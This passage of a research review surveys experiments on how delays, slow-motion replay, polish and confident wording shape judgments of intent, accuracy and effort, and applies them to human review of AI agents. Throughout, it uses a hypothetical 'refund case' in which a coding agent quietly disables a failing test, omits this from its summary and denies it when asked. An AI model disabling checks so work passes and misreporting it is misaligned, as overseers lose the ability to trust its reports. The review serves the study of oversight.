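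In a smaller study of confidence, *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012) filmed two people deciding which of two images contained a patch with higher contrast. The two people answered by moving a marble into one of two holes, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The researchers edited the clips so that every movement began after 300 milliseconds, which hid the time spent deciding and left only the speed of the hand.

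Thirteen observers watched 390 of these clips and guessed how confident each actor had been. Their guesses tracked the two actors' own confidence ratings and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Eleven of the 13 seemed to use their own movements as a standard. Observers who moved more slowly than the actors tended to rate the actors as more confident than themselves, and those who moved faster tended to rate them as less confident. The sample is tiny, but it makes sense to judge another person's hand movements against one's own.

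### Slow-motion video and perceived intent

Slow-motion replay makes an act seem to last longer without changing the act itself. *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 participants, using surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. Participants who saw the act in slow motion judged it more intentional than those who saw it at normal speed.

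This was partly because slow motion made the person seem to have had more time to act. Telling participants how much time had really passed reduced the bias but did not remove it, according to *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) in Chicago Booth Review, which is published by the business school where Eugene Caruso worked. These participants still felt that the gunman had longer than the number of seconds they were told.

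To estimate what this might mean for a trial, the researchers simulated 1,000 juries of 12 people. With the video at regular speed, 39 juries would have been unanimous for conviction before deliberating, compared with 150 in slow motion. Requiring unanimity magnifies small differences in individual votes. If each juror votes independently and with the same probability, 39 unanimous juries in 1,000 correspond to a 76% chance that any one juror votes to convict, and 150 correspond to 85%. That shift of nine percentage points is enough to produce nearly four times as many unanimous juries.

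In four more experiments with 2,737 participants, viewers who saw the footage at both speeds were less biased than those who saw only slow motion, but some bias remained, and press accounts differ on how much. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Can slow-motion video bias jury trials?*, juries who saw both versions were about 55% more likely to reach a unanimous first-degree murder verdict than juries who saw only the regular-speed version. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that people who watched both were just under twice as likely to vote for that verdict.

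Football referees are a useful comparison because they judge fouls professionally and regularly see them replayed. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) showed 60 tackles from international matches to 88 elite referees from five European countries. Each referee saw half of the tackles at normal speed and half at quarter speed, and chose no card, a yellow card or a red card for each. A panel of experienced former referees had already agreed on the correct decision for each clip.

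Slow motion made the referees harsher, raising the log-odds of a more severe decision by 0.90, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Under the published model, when a typical referee judges a typical tackle that the panel thought deserved a yellow card, the chance of a red rises from about 6% to 13%. For a tackle that the panel thought deserved a red, it rises from about 41% to 63%. The harsher decisions were errors on some clips and corrections on others, and overall agreement with the panel hardly changed, at 61% in real time and 63% in slow motion.

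Spitz and colleagues suspect that slow motion made the tackles look more premeditated, but they recorded only the referees' decisions. A referee might give a red card because the contact looked more violent, without changing their view of what the player intended.

Mather and Breivik (2020) did ask about intent in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*. Their participants were 80 of the 100 officials who handle matches in England's top two divisions. Each official watched each of 60 incidents twice, then judged whether the contact was deliberate. On average, they judged the contact deliberate in 53.8% of incidents when both viewings were in slow motion and 56.3% when both were in real time. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the earlier result.

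In slow motion, however, these officials rated incidents that had earned a yellow card in the original match as less deliberate and less severe, and tended to rate red-card incidents as more deliberate and more severe. Mather and Breivik conclude that slow motion may help officials tell moderate offences from serious ones. They suggest that football's lawmakers could relax their guidance, which generally reserves slow motion for facts such as the point of contact and recommends normal speed for judging the intensity of an offence.

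Expertise could explain only part of the difference in results. The English officials were experts, whereas Converse and colleagues recruited members of the public for the football experiment, but Spitz and colleagues also used experts. Differences in the clips could also have contributed. Converse and colleagues showed only a single tackle. In the English study, every clip lasted six seconds, so the real-time versions showed more of the build-up and aftermath while the slow ones concentrated on the contact. Spitz and colleagues showed exactly the same action at both speeds. It seems that slow motion can make lay viewers see more intent in a violent act, and that its effect on trained officials is unsettled.

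### The court dispute over premeditation

In October 2007 Lewis Jordan shot and killed police officer Charles Cassidy during a robbery at a Dunkin' Donuts in Philadelphia. (Press reports about the slow-motion research call him John Lewis.) According to Midpage's summary of *Commonwealth v. Jordan*, he pleaded guilty to murder generally, which left the jury to decide the degree. The jurors saw surveillance footage of the shooting in slow motion, found him guilty of first-degree murder and sentenced him to death.

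On appeal, the defence argued that the slowed footage had created a "false impression of premeditation" when the shot was only a reflex. Prosecutors replied that the jurors knew how much time had passed, because they had also watched the video at regular speed and the slow version had a timer superimposed. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania denied the appeal.

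Caruso and his colleagues later tested the prosecution's two safeguards. In their experiments, each safeguard reduced the bias but didn't remove it. This supports the defence's general point, but it doesn't show that slow motion changed this verdict. Jordan's jurors also heard eyewitnesses and evidence about his earlier robberies, and they discussed the case before deciding.

The legal meaning of premeditation complicates the argument on both sides. The standard in California's jury instruction, which does not govern Pennsylvania, is based on reflection rather than time. Under that standard, a timer can correct a juror's belief about how long the encounter lasted, but it does not show whether the gunman had decided to kill. Jurors who feel there was plenty of time still have to find evidence that the gunman used it to reflect.

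The same court considered slow-motion footage again in May 2016, in the appeal of Omar Cash. Midpage's *Commonwealth v. Cash* lists the video among many grounds of appeal and records that the court found no reversible error and affirmed the first-degree murder conviction and death sentence. Justice Wecht (2016), in *Commonwealth v. Cash, O., Aplt*, joined the majority in full but wrote separately about how trial courts should handle slow-motion evidence. Both rulings came before the experiments appeared in print that August.

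### When people prefer a gut decision

People don't always respect a decision more when someone has thought hard about it. In *Deciding to be Authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo gave 654 participants a choice in one of 12 areas of life, such as romance, investing, medicine or picking songs for a party. In each story, a quick gut feeling favoured one option, and an afternoon of listing and scoring the options' qualities favoured the other. Participants recommended intuition more for romance and deliberation more for investing.

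A second experiment asked 555 people about a character called Sarah, who faced the same conflict and followed either her gut or her scores. Participants saw her as more confident in her choice and more committed to it when she followed her gut, and this hardly varied across areas. They also tended to see the gut choice as more authentic, but much less so in investment and medicine. This authenticity advantage tended to be larger in areas where people in the first experiment had recommended intuition more strongly. The correlation was 0.82, but it is based on only 12 areas, and its confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 0.95.

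Two later experiments, with 177 and 526 participants, varied how important authenticity was. When it mattered more, participants gave intuition a larger role and viewed taking advice from an expert or an algorithm less favorably. The role they gave to deliberation did not change.

Sarah had both a gut feeling and a careful analysis in every version of the story, so participants could not have been judging her more harshly for taking time to think. The results therefore concern whether people think a decision should rest on intuition or analysis, and bear on speed only because people associate intuition with quick decisions. Oktar and Lombrozo describe a study by Tetlock and colleagues in which the time spent thinking did vary. A hospital administrator chose to spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life. Participants were angrier with him when he agonised over the decision than when he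 made it quickly, although he did the right thing in both versions.

### Why the same speed gets opposite readings

An observer can see how long a delay lasted but has to guess what filled the time, and that guess depends on what the observer wants to know.

| What observers judged | Fast suggests | Slow suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character, after a bad act | Certainty, so a worse person | Conflict, so a less bad one |
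| Sincerity of a simple answer | Honesty | Suppressing or inventing something |
| Quality of a difficult decision | Too little thought | Care |
| Whether a violent act was intended | Reflex | Time to form an intention |

The first and last rows seem to contradict each other, since extra time makes Pamela look better and a gunman look worse. This is probably because observers of the shooting had to decide whether there was an intention, and forming one takes at least a moment. Pamela's intention was clear, so observers judged how wholeheartedly she held it, and three days of hesitation suggested that part of her objected. Extra time might therefore make the same act look more intentional and the person who did it less wicked. This remains a conjecture, because none of these researchers tested both judgments across the whole range from a fraction of a second to several days.

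Criminal law can treat deliberation as making a killing worse, but participants in Critcher's first experiment thought less badly of the wallet thief who had deliberated. A reviewer could likewise treat an agent's slow, harmful act as premeditated, which is close to the legal view, or as half-hearted, which is the everyday view those participants took.

In the refund case, reviewers could seem to disagree about the agent when they are only answering different questions. A reviewer judging whether its summary is honest may find the speed reassuring, while one judging whether it skipped the test on purpose may think 40 seconds was plenty of time to decide to skip it.

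### Reading a log as slow-motion replay

The slow-motion experiments suggest a possible problem with reading an agent's log line by line. This extrapolation is untested, since no participant in those experiments read a log or judged an AI system.

Suppose the reviewer spends ten minutes reading the full log of the refund job. The run lasted 40 seconds, so the reviewer is going through it at one fifteenth of its original speed, much slower than the referees' quarter-speed clips. The edit that added the skip marker may have taken a fraction of a second, but it has its own line in the log, just below the failing test, and the reviewer stops there to think. The reviewer could easily come away feeling that the agent had also stopped there to think. Timestamps might not prevent this, because viewers who knew how much time had elapsed still saw more intent in slow motion.

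Reading a log closely differs from watching a slowed video because a log can contain new evidence, while slow motion mostly stretches out what was already visible. A plan to skip failing tests, written before the work began, would be a sign of premeditation however quickly a reviewer read it. Close reading might also help reviewers distinguish a slip from a deliberate shortcut, as slow motion seemed to help the English officials distinguish yellow-card offences from red-card ones.

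A reviewer who feels that the agent had plenty of chance to consider the edit could also be right by accident, since a model may write hundreds of tokens in a few seconds. How much the agent wrote between the test failing and the marker appearing would be a better, though incomplete, indication of that chance.

Researchers could test the analogy by giving two groups of reviewers the same log for the same total time. One group would see the lines appear slowly, one by one. The other would see them appear at the speed of the original run, then use the remaining time to read the finished log. Both groups would say whether the agent meant to leave the test switched off. If the researchers already knew why the test was off in each run, they could also find out whether the slower display made reviewers more accurate or only more suspicious.

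## Experiments on how people read the timing of algorithms and chatbots

Observers who judged Pamela or the gunman assumed that person had intentions, but people may not assume this about a machine. Psychologists have studied whether people ascribe intentions to machines, and other researchers have studied how people interpret a machine's speed, but the two groups have hardly overlapped.

### Whether people ascribe intentions to machines

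In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 US participants one of 12 versions of a story about a farm, where Jarvis spreads a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company or an AI robot, and either knows about the side effect or doesn't. In half the versions, a dry season follows and many people fall ill. In the other half, heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill.

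When the story said that Jarvis knew, participants agreed that Jarvis knew, whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. Knowingly running a risk like this is roughly what lawyers call recklessness. Participants mostly disagreed that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water, and again their ratings did not differ significantly between the three. With only about 43 people per version, the experiment could have missed modest differences. It did find that participants ascribed less knowledge to the robot than to the human employee when the story said that Jarvis knew and people fell ill.

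Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people are only speaking loosely when they say that a robot knows something. They offered participants weaker wordings, such as "had information" or the word "knew" in inverted commas. Participants didn't favour these for the robot any more than for the employee.

When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They even tended to blame it less than a robot that had done the same thing but been lucky with the rain. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human to hold responsible.

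Intention also seems to count for less when people judge a machine. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, collected valid answers from 625 British participants about a character called Alice, who was either a person or one of four machines. In nine scenarios, such as plagiarising song lyrics or giving women smaller pay rises, participants rated how wrong, how harmful (H) and how intentional (I) her action was. With these ratings on scales from 0 to 1, the fitted equations were

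wrongness of a human's act = 0.16 + 0.20H + 0.37I + 0.23HI

wrongness of a machine's act = 0.20 + 0.33H + 0.22I + 0.16HI

When an act is moderately harmful (H = 0.5), making it wholly intentional rather than wholly unintentional adds 0.49 to its wrongness if a human did it, but only 0.30 if a machine did. The gap narrowed when the researchers described the machine as more capable of planning and acting, but not when they described it as more capable of feeling. Overseers might therefore care more about the intentions of a coding agent that writes its own to-do list than about those of a calculator.

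The wording of a story affects the answers too. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) covers seven experiments that varied whether an action turned out well or badly. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, participants judged its actions equally intentional whether the result was good or bad, but they judged a human's actions more intentional when the result was bad. Without the mental terms, they judged both robots' and humans' actions more intentional when the result was good. A reviewer's opinion of an agent's intentions could also depend on whether the incident report says that the agent "decided" to skip a test or that the test was disabled.

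Overseers might also overlook outside causes. In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, participants attributed a robot's behaviour to its disposition, rather than to the situation, more strongly than they did a human's. Someone with this habit would be slow to consider that a busy server may have delayed a reply.

People are therefore willing to attribute knowledge, and sometimes intentions, to machines, though they treat these somewhat differently from human knowledge and intentions. None of these experiments varied how long the machine took.

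### Slow forecasts from algorithms

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. In the first, participants imagined being a university admissions officer consulting either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast about how well applicants would do. They read that the prediction came, for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause", and rated its accuracy. Participants rated slow colleagues as more accurate than fast ones, but the slow algorithm as less accurate than the fast one. They also said they would be more willing to use the predictions they rated as more accurate. A second study, about sales forecasts, had the same result.

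The third study repeated the sales task with 486 participants and added a question about effort. These are the average accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Source of the prediction | Fast | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Answering slowly raised the colleague's rating by 1.51 points and lowered the algorithm's by only 0.22. The slow colleague and the slow algorithm received almost the same rating. Most of the difference between these effects comes from participants' low opinion of a colleague who answers a hard question immediately.

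The accuracy question in this study reminded participants of the algorithm's speed, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. But slow algorithms were also rated lower in studies without the reminder. In one, 236 participants rated 12 real football predictions, which were either all described as fast or all described as slow. Slow predictions scored 4.33 and fast ones 4.77 on the first match, and the gap grew to 3.96 and 4.74 by the last, as people saw more of the algorithm.

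Slowness also affected what people said they would do and, in one study, what they chose. Two hundred participants said they were more likely to disregard StatCast and ask a colleague if the prediction had been slow (3.90 out of 7) than if it had been fast (3.48). A separate group that was told nothing about timing averaged 3.54, close to the fast figure, which suggests that slowness put people off more than speed attracted them.

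In the last study, 200 participants saw response times in seconds, about 1 to 3 for fast predictions and 11 to 13 for slow ones, and picked three predictions to bet on. Each correct one earned them five pence. They chose fast predictions 63.5% of the time. American participants, who knew less about the English teams, did so 68% of the time and British ones 59%, so people may lean on speed more when they can't judge the content. (The researchers abandoned a planned exclusion rule that would have removed 98 of the 200 participants.)

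### How perceived difficulty could explain the difference

Efendić and colleagues think that people draw the same inference about effort from slow predictions by humans and algorithms but apply it differently. Participants believed that a slow prediction had taken more effort in both cases. But 81% thought that predicting sales was difficult for a human, while 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. People seem to expect more effort to produce a better result only when the task is difficult.

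The ratings partly support this. Participants who thought a colleague had put in more effort also thought the prediction was more accurate, and perceived effort statistically accounted for the whole benefit of slowness. For the algorithm, perceived effort was unrelated to perceived accuracy.

This explains why slowness doesn't help an algorithm, but not why it hurts. If effort is irrelevant, people should judge a slow algorithm as favorably as a fast one. Efendić and colleagues acknowledge that something else must be responsible and suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug.

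They then varied difficulty directly in two studies with 100 participants each, one about students' success and the other about employees' absences. Participants read that the forecaster had nine or ten useful pieces of information, which made the prediction easy, or only one or two, which made it very difficult. In both studies, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones when the prediction was difficult. When it was easy, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in the first study, but speed made no significant difference in the second.

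Efendić and colleagues conclude that speed has a similar effect for humans and algorithms once difficulty is set explicitly, but their figures don't fully support this. In both studies, the effect of speed still depended significantly on whether a person or an algorithm made the prediction. Overall, slowness made the human colleague seem more accurate but had no significant effect on how accurate the algorithm seemed. Difficulty therefore matters, but setting it explicitly did not remove the difference between people and machines. In a further study in their supplementary material, however, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate for both humans and algorithms of average expertise.

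Slower responses also helped in a laboratory experiment by Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023), *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*. The researchers gave 116 students AI advice after a short or long response time and paid them based on their performance. Students showed less algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm's advice, when the response time was long. This held for tasks that called for either quick or slow thinking. A simple version of the difficulty account would predict a benefit mainly on harder tasks, although students don't necessarily consider the tasks that make them think slowly to be hard for an AI.

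### Waiting for a chatbot's first word

Participants in the studies by Efendić and colleagues only read about delays. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had participants experience them. They built a chat page around GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, and held back the first word of every answer for 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The rest of the text appeared at 25 tokens per second in all conditions.

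Each of the 240 American participants had one of the three waits throughout. They completed three tasks with the chatbot's help, either creating something, such as a product slogan, or getting advice, such as how to reply to a friend who is thinking of becoming an artist. Afterwards they rated the answers from 1 to 7 and said whether they had noticed a delay.

| Wait for the first word | Rated thoughtfulness | Share who noticed a delay |
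| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 27% |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 66% |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | 82% |

Participants rated the chatbot's answers as more thoughtful after a 9-second wait than after a 2-second wait, by about 0.3 standard deviations (calculated here from the published figures). Waiting 20 seconds did not raise the rating further. Participants also rated the answers as more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19). The delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings: clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trust and whether the answers met expectations. It also did not change how often participants wrote prompts or copied text.

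For the thoughtfulness question, participants judged whether the answers "were thoughtful and took the nuances of the task into account", which is closer to judging the text than what happened during the wait. Evidence about the wait comes from the 140 people who noticed a delay and described in their own words how it had affected them. Of these, 43 (31%, or 18% of all participants) took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, 63 (45%) wrote that it had made little or no difference, and about 14% suspected a technical problem such as a bad connection.

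Tan and colleagues dropped 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended, which weakens the study because removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

Publicity for the study overstated the result. In *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, published by her engineering school, NYU Tandon, Tan says that timing "shapes how intelligence is perceived" and that a pause can make "the same response" feel more thoughtful. The headline of NYU Tandon's *Faster Isn't Better* says that slower chatbots "seem more intelligent", and Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that a delay could make a "subpar model seem smarter".

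None of the seven ratings was about intelligence. Participants also saw different responses, because GPT-4o wrote a new answer to whatever each of them typed. Random assignment should have made the answers about equally good on average across groups, so comparing the groups is still reasonable. But the experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether a delay makes a weak model seem as good as a strong one.

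Other experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants used chatbots that displayed their "thinking", and commonly described the time this took as effort. But in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), where delays ranged from 1.5 to 6.5 seconds, participants rated slower agents as less competent and less engaging. When asked which agents they disliked, 33 of 54 participants picked ones with the longest delay.

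In the master's thesis *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (Lavnikevich, 2026), 36 people read answers and 34 others heard them, after a delay of either 0.4 or 6 seconds, and said whether they believed each one. The answers were written in advance, so the wording didn't vary with the delay. Lavnikevich expected people to believe quick answers to simple questions and slow answers to complex ones. The results leaned that way for text, but listeners tended to believe quick answers generally, and the predicted pattern was not statistically significant in either experiment. Samples this small could easily miss a real effect. Participants knew that half the answers were wrong, yet they believed 65% of those they read and 68% of those they heard.

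### Answers that appear all at once

The largest body of evidence comes from people using chatbots for their own purposes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and can vote for the better answer. From March 2026, when someone asked a question that a model had recently answered, the site randomly chose whether to generate a new answer or reuse the stored one. New answers appeared as the model wrote them, which typically took 4.3 seconds for these questions, while stored answers appeared in full in about 0.3 seconds.

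When a stored answer competed with a new one and the visitor picked a winner, the stored answer won only 22% of the time. The quality of the stored texts did not explain this. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received such votes in both forms, and on average the same text won 57% of them when it unfolded on screen and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors' reasons sounded like criticisms of the content. When the text appeared at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

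Stored answers differed from new ones both in how long they took and in whether visitors could watch them being written, so comparing the two doesn't show that people reward a longer wait. A second analysis covered 324,029 conversations in which both answers unfolded on screen and some were slow because of heavy traffic. Slower answers did not win noticeably more often. The estimated effect of doubling the wait lies between a loss of 5.4 percentage points and a gain of 1.4. Watching the text appear seems to be what matters, perhaps because people give credit for visible work or because unfolding text is easier to follow. The votes don't show which explanation is right.

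Each doubling of the wait for the first pair of answers did lower the chance that a visitor asked another question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. In 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from a public research collection, Chen and colleagues also found that users were less likely to continue after heavy traffic had slowed a reply.

These results don't contradict those of Tan and colleagues, who delayed only the first word and kept the writing speed constant. Chen and colleagues measured the time to the last word, which was 20 seconds for a typical answer in the larger analysis. Both situations differ from the refund case, where the reviewer waits 40 seconds and then receives 300 lines at once. The reviewer might find the change superficial because it arrived in one piece, based on the French evidence, or thoughtful because of the wait, based on the American evidence.

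### Slow decisions about moral trade-offs

*Reverence over Rapidness*, an undated seminar abstract by Yang, describes twelve experiments with 6,971 participants. People thought more highly of an AI decision-maker when it took longer over moral trade-offs than over non-moral trade-offs with the same structure. The moral problems included the trolley problem (whether to sacrifice one person to save several) and decisions about dividing resources. The effect disappeared when the slower decision involved no moral issue or no trade-off, but it persisted when the extra time led to worse outcomes.

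Yang's explanation is unusual among these studies because she attributes the effect mainly to a general feeling that good decision-makers take their time over moral questions, not to beliefs about the AI's mind or the quality of its decisions. If she is right, people can approve of a slow AI without thinking that it deliberated, so researchers should not treat approval alone as evidence of perceived deliberation.

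Searches of the web and a large preprint archive found no full paper for the abstract. The abstract omits the effect sizes and the length of the delays, so it is difficult to know how much to rely on the experiments.

Yang's result also seems to conflict with the story of the hospital administrator, whom participants resented for agonising over whether to spend money to save a boy. The distinction between tragic and taboo trade-offs, which Efendić and colleagues describe from Tetlock's research, may resolve this. Thinking for a long time about a tragic trade-off, such as one life against another, shows respect for what is at stake, but doing so about a taboo one, such as a life against money, suggests that the decision-maker was tempted. An AI that hesitated over a taboo trade-off might therefore lose approval, though Yang's abstract doesn't mention such a test.

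### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | What participants judged | Effect of a slower response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efendić and colleagues | Accuracy of an algorithm's prediction | Usually lower |
| Lebedeva and colleagues | AI advice, through their aversion to it | Less aversion |
| Tan and colleagues | Thoughtfulness of a chatbot's answers | Higher after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2 |
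| Tan and colleagues | Trust in a chatbot's information | No significant change |
| *Mitigating Response Delays* | Competence of a virtual agent | Lower |
| Lavnikevich | Whether to believe an AI's answer | No clear effect |
| Chen and colleagues | The better of two unfolding answers | No detectable change |
| Yang | An AI's handling of a moral trade-off | More appreciation |

Perceived difficulty explains part of this. People may regard a sales forecast as routine calculation but think advice about a friend's career requires thought, even from a machine. The evidence is indirect, since Tan and colleagues didn't ask participants how difficult they thought the tasks were for the chatbot. The effect of the delay also didn't differ significantly between creating and advising.

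The moral weight of a decision may have a separate effect on how people judge its timing. If Yang's results hold up, people approve of time spent on a moral trade-off even when it does not improve the decision. They have no such reason to value slowness in a forecast of next month's sales.

Reading about a delay also differs from experiencing one. A participant who reads that an algorithm answered "after an extended period of time" can't miss the delay, and may take the phrase to mean that something was wrong. Someone who waits nine seconds for a chatbot often doesn't notice, or uses the time to reread the question. But experiencing a delay isn't enough to make people favour slowness, because the participants who disliked the slow virtual agents had also waited for them. They may have expected a conversation partner to reply within a second or two.

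Machines have changed since 2020. StatCast was a statistical tool that produced a number, so people had little reason to imagine it pausing to think. A chatbot writes in sentences and takes turns, so its pauses resemble those in human conversation. Many companies now also sell a slower "thinking" mode alongside a fast one, and users learn from this to associate waiting with better answers. Tan and colleagues expect such associations to shift as people gain experience, so ratings of GPT-4o may not predict how people will interpret delays in later systems.

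No experiment here varied more than two of these factors, so their relative importance is unknown. A direct test would give people the same forecast from a plain statistical tool and from a chatbot, and would have some people read about the delay while others waited through it.

### The missing experiments on intention

A search of a large preprint archive found no studies that measured whether people infer intention or deceit from an AI's delay, though a single search could have missed relevant work, particularly in journals. None of the experiments described here asked about premeditation. Stuart and Kneer measured the knowledge and desires that people ascribe to a robot, but told participants nothing about its speed. Tan and colleagues varied speed but did not measure what mental states people ascribed, although some participants made remarks about thinking.

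The results on human timing don't fill this gap. Suppose the reviewer in the refund case asks the agent whether it switched off any tests, and the agent says no after ten seconds. In Ziano and Wang's experiments, a person who paused before a simple denial seemed less sincere. Stuart and Kneer mention earlier work by Kneer in which people were as willing to ascribe lies and deceptive intentions to robots as to humans, so the reviewer could well find the agent less sincere too. But the reviewer could also assume that the agent was searching its log, and then the pause would make the denial more believable.

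Researchers could easily adapt Ziano and Wang's method to AI agents. They could show people an identical denial after different delays, tell some that it came from a contractor and others that it came from an AI agent, and ask separately about sincerity, intention and premeditation. Separate questions matter because people may welcome a thoughtful assistant when they want help with a slogan, but take the same thoughtfulness as a sign of planning when it comes before the assistant disables a test.

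## Experiments on polish, tone and displayed reasoning

A reviewer impressed by the 300 tidy lines in the refund case may be inferring from their tidiness that the change took a lot of work, and from the work that the change is good. Psychologists studying the effort heuristic have tested the second inference by telling people how long something took to make. The first inference, from tidiness to effort, is much less reliable when a machine did the work.

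### From known effort to judged quality

Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) reported the best-known experiments in *The effort heuristic*. They showed people the same objects and changed only how long each had supposedly taken to make. In the first experiment, participants read a poem and were told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those who thought it had taken 18 hours rated it more highly and expected a magazine to pay more for it.

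In the second experiment, participants judged two paintings by Deborah Kleven. Half believed that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half believed the reverse. Participants preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought it had. Self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did.

In the third experiment, participants saw a picture of a piece of medieval armour and were told it had taken a blacksmith 15 or 110 hours. The hours affected their ratings more when the picture was low-resolution. People therefore seem to rely on effort most when they can't see the quality, and a reviewer with no time to read 300 lines is in much the same position.

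These results have only partly held up. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the first two experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*. Their first attempt supported the finding about the paintings but not the one about the poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment had mixed results. Participants judging two paintings could compare the hours directly, which may have made the difference hard to ignore. A reviewer usually sees one change at a time, which is closer to the poem experiment, where the evidence is weaker.

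People don't always rate work more highly when they think it took more effort. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) told some participants that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. A subtler version changed only whether participants rated the work's quality or the artist's talent first. Whether participants took effort as a sign of quality depended on which belief they had in mind. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raters gave lower scores to drawings from a test of everyday creativity when the drawings had supposedly taken more effort.

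More effort doesn't necessarily produce better work, either. In *Work More, Then Feel More* (2014), people who put more effort into writing an advertising slogan rated their own slogan higher, at an average of 4.84 versus 3.95. But 24 independent judges rated the two sets of slogans almost the same, at 2.54 and 2.48 out of 7. This experiment concerned people's own effort, so it suggests a separate risk for overseers, that someone who has spent an hour steering a coding agent might overrate the result because of the effort they put in.

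### From visible finish to unseen effort

A person who hands in a long, tidy report with no mistakes has probably worked on it for a while. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* (2026), a study of how people respond to labels on online content, points out that generative AI weakens this link between polish and effort because it can quickly produce things that once took people a long time. Someone scrolling through short videos rarely sees how they were made and has to guess from the available cues.

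A label can be one of those cues. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) found that people judged pictures less favourably when they were labelled as made by AI rather than by a human. The label's effect on how much people liked a picture and how beautiful they found it depended on how much effort they thought had gone into it, but its effect on how profound or valuable they found the picture did not. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025), a review of this research, considers whether people assume by default that AI works quickly, and whether telling them about the time and effort involved would reduce their dislike.

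These studies suggest that labeling polished work as AI-made can lead people to infer less effort from it. If so, an overseer who knows that an agent wrote the refund change may not think it took much work, but could still take its polish as a sign that the agent is capable. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites research in which users took fluent text as evidence that a model understood the subject, even when its performance on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise.

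### Confident wording and missed errors

Tone is easier to study than overall polish, because researchers can change a few words and leave the rest alone. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this with AI reasoning about moral questions. Each of 800 participants saw a picture with a short scenario, a chain of reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some chains were sound, while in others the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

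They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions and "definitely" and "obvious" in confident ones. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
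| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% (calculated here from the published coefficient). It had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

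Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. But the percentages for tone must include the sound chains, because participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones overall. Part of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms, because participants became more reluctant to object to anything. Confident wording probably also made some people overlook real flaws, since the effect was largest for missing steps.

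Their other main conclusion is that users often equate trust with agreement. Trust and agreement ratings had a correlation of 0.82, and people who gave higher ratings were less likely to have reported an error. Among participants who saw a flawed chain, those who missed the flaw gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound chains, while those who reported an error gave 1.99. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless. Everyone answered the error question first, so people who reported an error may have lowered their later ratings to be consistent.

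The missing steps matter most for the refund case, where the agent's summary leaves out the disabled test. Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page, rather than compare two sentences that are. People may also assume that a missing step was too obvious to mention. The 39% figure may not carry over from moral reasoning about a picture to a summary of code, but omissions are probably hard to notice there too.

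None of these questions measured what participants thought the model intended. Participants who spotted a missing step were not asked whether they thought the model had made a mistake or was hiding something.

### AI reviewers and missing steps

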